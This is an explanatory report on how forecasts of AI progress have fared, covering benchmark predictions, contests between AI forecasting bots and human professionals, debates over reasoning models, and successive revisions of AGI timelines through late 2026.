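| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% by the time the organisers updated the survey's starting figures. The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the survey used an outdated starting value. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

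People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in this survey than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to real work. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for either side's timeline.

The LEAP panel's experts did worse on the Millennium Prize question, where they had put the chance at 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, according to AI Forecast Ledger's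 *The Wire* (2026). The event's early arrival does not by itself make the 60% forecast wrong. But if the chance had been the same every year, it would have been only about 6% a year, and most experts probably thought the later years more likely.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found that most were too cautious. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own March 2025 forecast was also too low, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026),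 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had been slower than they forecast in AI 2027, at about 65% of the predicted pace.

These errors are not independent. If AI progressed faster than forecasters expected, they would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the many misses may reflect a single mistake. But superforecasters made that mistake in 2022 and were still making it in 2026.

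### Scoring AI systems as forecasters

Researchers have also tested whether AI itself can forecast events. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, one question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the record stands and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it falls. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

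Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 90% and says so can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.10, which is worse.

The McIntosh question comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and records of riots, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The events have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Tests on past events are less reliable because the answers can be in the training data or turn up in a web search.

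*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported forecasting scores, where lower is better, of 0.131 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Superforecasters scored 0.081. A forecaster who always gave 68% to the correct answer would score about 0.10, and one who always gave 72% would score about 0.08. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

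GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, answered none of the same questions. The researchers therefore adjusted each score for question difficulty and linked the two sets of questions through models that had answered both. On market questions, GPT-4.5's prompt also included the market's forecast, which the model mostly copied. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts, and 26 of 122 were identical. Bastani and colleagues therefore keep a separate ranking for models that are not given market forecasts. But most of the models had no access to news, which probably lowered their scores.

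### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a more direct contest. It asked ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, some of the same questions as the bots, which are AI systems that outside developers and Metaculus build. The Pros' forecasts stayed hidden, so the bots couldn't copy them. The questions included numerical and multiple-choice ones as well as yes-or-no ones, and bots could search for news. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, which it chose by their results on other questions, and compared it with the team of Pros. On a yes-or-no question where the answer is yes, the bots' score is

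100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative average means that the Pros were more accurate.

Metaculus found that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning that on average they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). The bots had scored −17.7 in the first quarter, so they showed no sign of catching up in the months when ForecastBench measured steady improvement. Differences in the questions may explain some of the contrast between the Metaculus and ForecastBench results. Many of ForecastBench's automatically generated questions require looking up how often a statistic has risen in the past, a task well suited to AI.

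Bots did much better in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. A system from the start-up Mantic came fourth out of more than 500 entrants in the autumn 2025 Cup, which ended in January 2026. But most entrants answer only some of the questions, and rankings add up points across all of them, which favours those who answer more. A simple bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 23rd in the same tournament, but it ranked only in the middle of the 42 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Mantic's result was impressive, but it does not show that its system was better than the professionals.

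### The contest in late 2026

The gap between the bots and the Pros nearly disappeared during 2026. In Metaculus's spring contest, the bots scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Neither difference is statistically significant. Individual Pros kept more of an advantage, taking the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

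AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench a few months before the projected date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically level with superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the statistical link between old and new questions weakens over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

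Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objected that the top systems might just be repackaging market prices. Its *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions, but the AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market figures. Dominus (2026), a forum analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. Market questions with visible prices are therefore a poor way to compare the skill of the two. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because the Pros' forecasts were hidden, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market on the same event.

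In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), but thinks AI is now close to the best humans. AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. One company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question.

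Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, are harder for AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters. Like humans, AI systems are also poor at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%.

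## The dispute over reasoning models and the later dates of late 2025

Most forecasters underestimated AI in 2025, but late that year several of those who expected AGI soonest changed their forecasts to later dates, partly because of doubts about reasoning models. AI companies train these models by giving a language model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Companies had expanded this training rapidly since 2024, but researchers disagreed about whether it taught models anything new and how long the expansion could continue.

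### New ability or greater reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. Each model had a set number of attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

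Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves each in 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the untrained one 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the untrained model has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, chance of solving each problem, so it almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

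Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but causes it to lose some of the rare ones. If so, the gains would stop once the model reliably solved the problems it used to solve only occasionally, and further progress would need a better underlying model.

But their evidence came from fairly small models, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages took a model to a perfect score on a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies, so reinforcement learning can add ability in at least some cases. The distinction is also less important for forecasting, because an AI that fixes a bug once in 128 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt, while one that fixes it almost every time saves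 a programmer's work.

In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help.

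*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which six or more pairs cannot do in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, the models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials.

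The Apple team dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but maintained that length did not explain the failures. With ten disks, models typically went wrong within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found some support for each side. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a large enough boat, but failed on towers of around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

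A small, steady error rate can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy as puzzles get longer. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the six-disk Tower of Hanoi (63 moves) about half the time and the eight-disk version (255 moves) only 8% of the time. The Apple results are therefore better evidence of unreliability over long sequences than of a ceiling on reasoning. METR's time horizons, which also depend on that kind of reliability, kept growing.

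### How long the training could keep growing

The other dispute was about money and chips. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power that goes into training a model. A company can then increase that share's computing power 100 times while only doubling the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Scaling up reinforcement learning therefore costs little at first but becomes very expensive once it takes up most of the budget.

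Kokotajlo used this argument in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post to explain why time horizons had grown faster since 2024. On this view, growth would soon fall back towards the long-run rate. He thought it less likely that horizons had begun the acceleration that AI 2027 assumed, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody had a theoretical reason to expect progress on those to accelerate. In April 2026, new models were still following the faster trend.

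### The developer trial and GPT-5

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

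The trial was small, and developers who know a project well have less to gain from AI than newcomers. But the trial cast doubt on forecasts that relied on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helped them. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's technical staff later estimated, at the median, that AI made their coding twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that a follow-up study by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might not let them use it.

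GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by then. Progress that year was still faster than the historical average, but much of the gain might have come from a single jump with the release of o3. GPT-5 also probably didn't use a much better underlying model than its predecessors, which suggested that OpenAI expected little from building one.

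Greenblatt cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because steady, fast progress still pointed to automation in the early 2030s. The reasoning behind the lower figure for 2029 went in steps:

1. AI must first complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. At the 170-day doubling time that Greenblatt expected, that was four years away. Getting there by the start of 2028 would take doublings every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance.
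2. Moving from there to the automation of all research engineering would probably take about two more years, since real work is harder than benchmark tasks.
3. Automating the rest of AI research, such as choosing what to study, might take another three to 18 months.

### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows each forecaster's median at the time.

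| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland changed his forecast in July after the corrections to AI 2027's timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow developers down. Kokotajlo changed his in August after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland changed his again in November because of early results from a new model. These changes were modest compared with the two forecasters' earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median had moved from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by November 2020, and Lifland's had been 2060 in 2021.

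### The AI Futures Model

The group published the new model on 31 December 2025. Like one of the April models, it extends METR's trend, but it ties time horizons to effective compute, the measure GATE uses, instead of calendar time. If an AI company's computing power or staff grows more slowly, time horizons also grow more slowly. The main milestone is now an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the model, AI then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researchers, and later improves itself without human help.

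With every setting at Lifland's median, the April model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

- two years because AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding
- one year from new parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons
- one year from slower growth in computing power and research staff
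- one year because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, which the old model had ignored

The first item mostly corrected mistakes. The April model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But ideas get harder to find, so a single doubling of effort speeds up progress only for a while. In the new model, AI also contributes less to research before it can automate coding, and about half of that reduction came from fixing the bug in how the old code handled AI's growing contribution.

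The forecasters say these modelling improvements changed their views more than new evidence did. Slower growth in 80% time horizons than they had expected accounted for only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift. The later dates therefore mostly reflected errors in the April model and were weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

The new model was also very sensitive to assumptions that the data could not settle. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing accelerating growth in time horizons with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo left the median unchanged but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would not arrive by 2050.

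### A mode compared with a median

Newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared 2027, the year the group had thought most likely, with the date the new model gave on Lifland's median settings. The articles attributed that result to Kokotajlo.

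The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new medians. Counting from mid-2027, his AGI forecast seems to have moved by about three and a half years, to December 2030. But his median in April 2025 was already 2028, so the actual change was about two and a half years. Some articles also wrongly implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

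### The return to earlier dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, but this figure averaged very uneven results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At the 65% pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

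Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), because of METR's revised tasks and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

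By August the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. It had also found a measure it preferred to time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

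5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is crucial. With the 1.04 at the bottom of METR's range, the same formula gives spring 2030. With the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, it gives September 2027. The gap between what developers believe and what a trial measures therefore changes the forecast by two and a half years.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their August forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance, even on Kokotajlo's settings.

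All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Extending recent trends without further acceleration put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their model gave a median date of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

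Unlike most of the shift in December 2025, this update responded to new evidence about AI. But the biggest influence was METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they had no firm explanation for why their model had been so wrong.

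### Patel and Erdil

Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic abilities to learn and were therefore less useful at work, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

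METR's report on Anthropic was one reason, and progress in mathematics was another. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and seldom need a new theory. Persistently trying many well-defined ideas could be enough. However, the models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which is a reason for caution because that part of AI research is hard to check automatically.

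Many forecasters did not return to early dates. LEAP's median expert still put AGI around 2050 in the spring, and in late November Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of extreme superintelligence within about three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

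Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thought that once AI automates research, progress would probably accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil accepted that this feedback loop was possible but saw too little evidence that it would last through many orders of magnitude of improvement. AI 2027's takeoff model and GATE differ on the same point, and faster research at Anthropic does not settle it, because the company's computing power has been growing too. Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicted that AI that year could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
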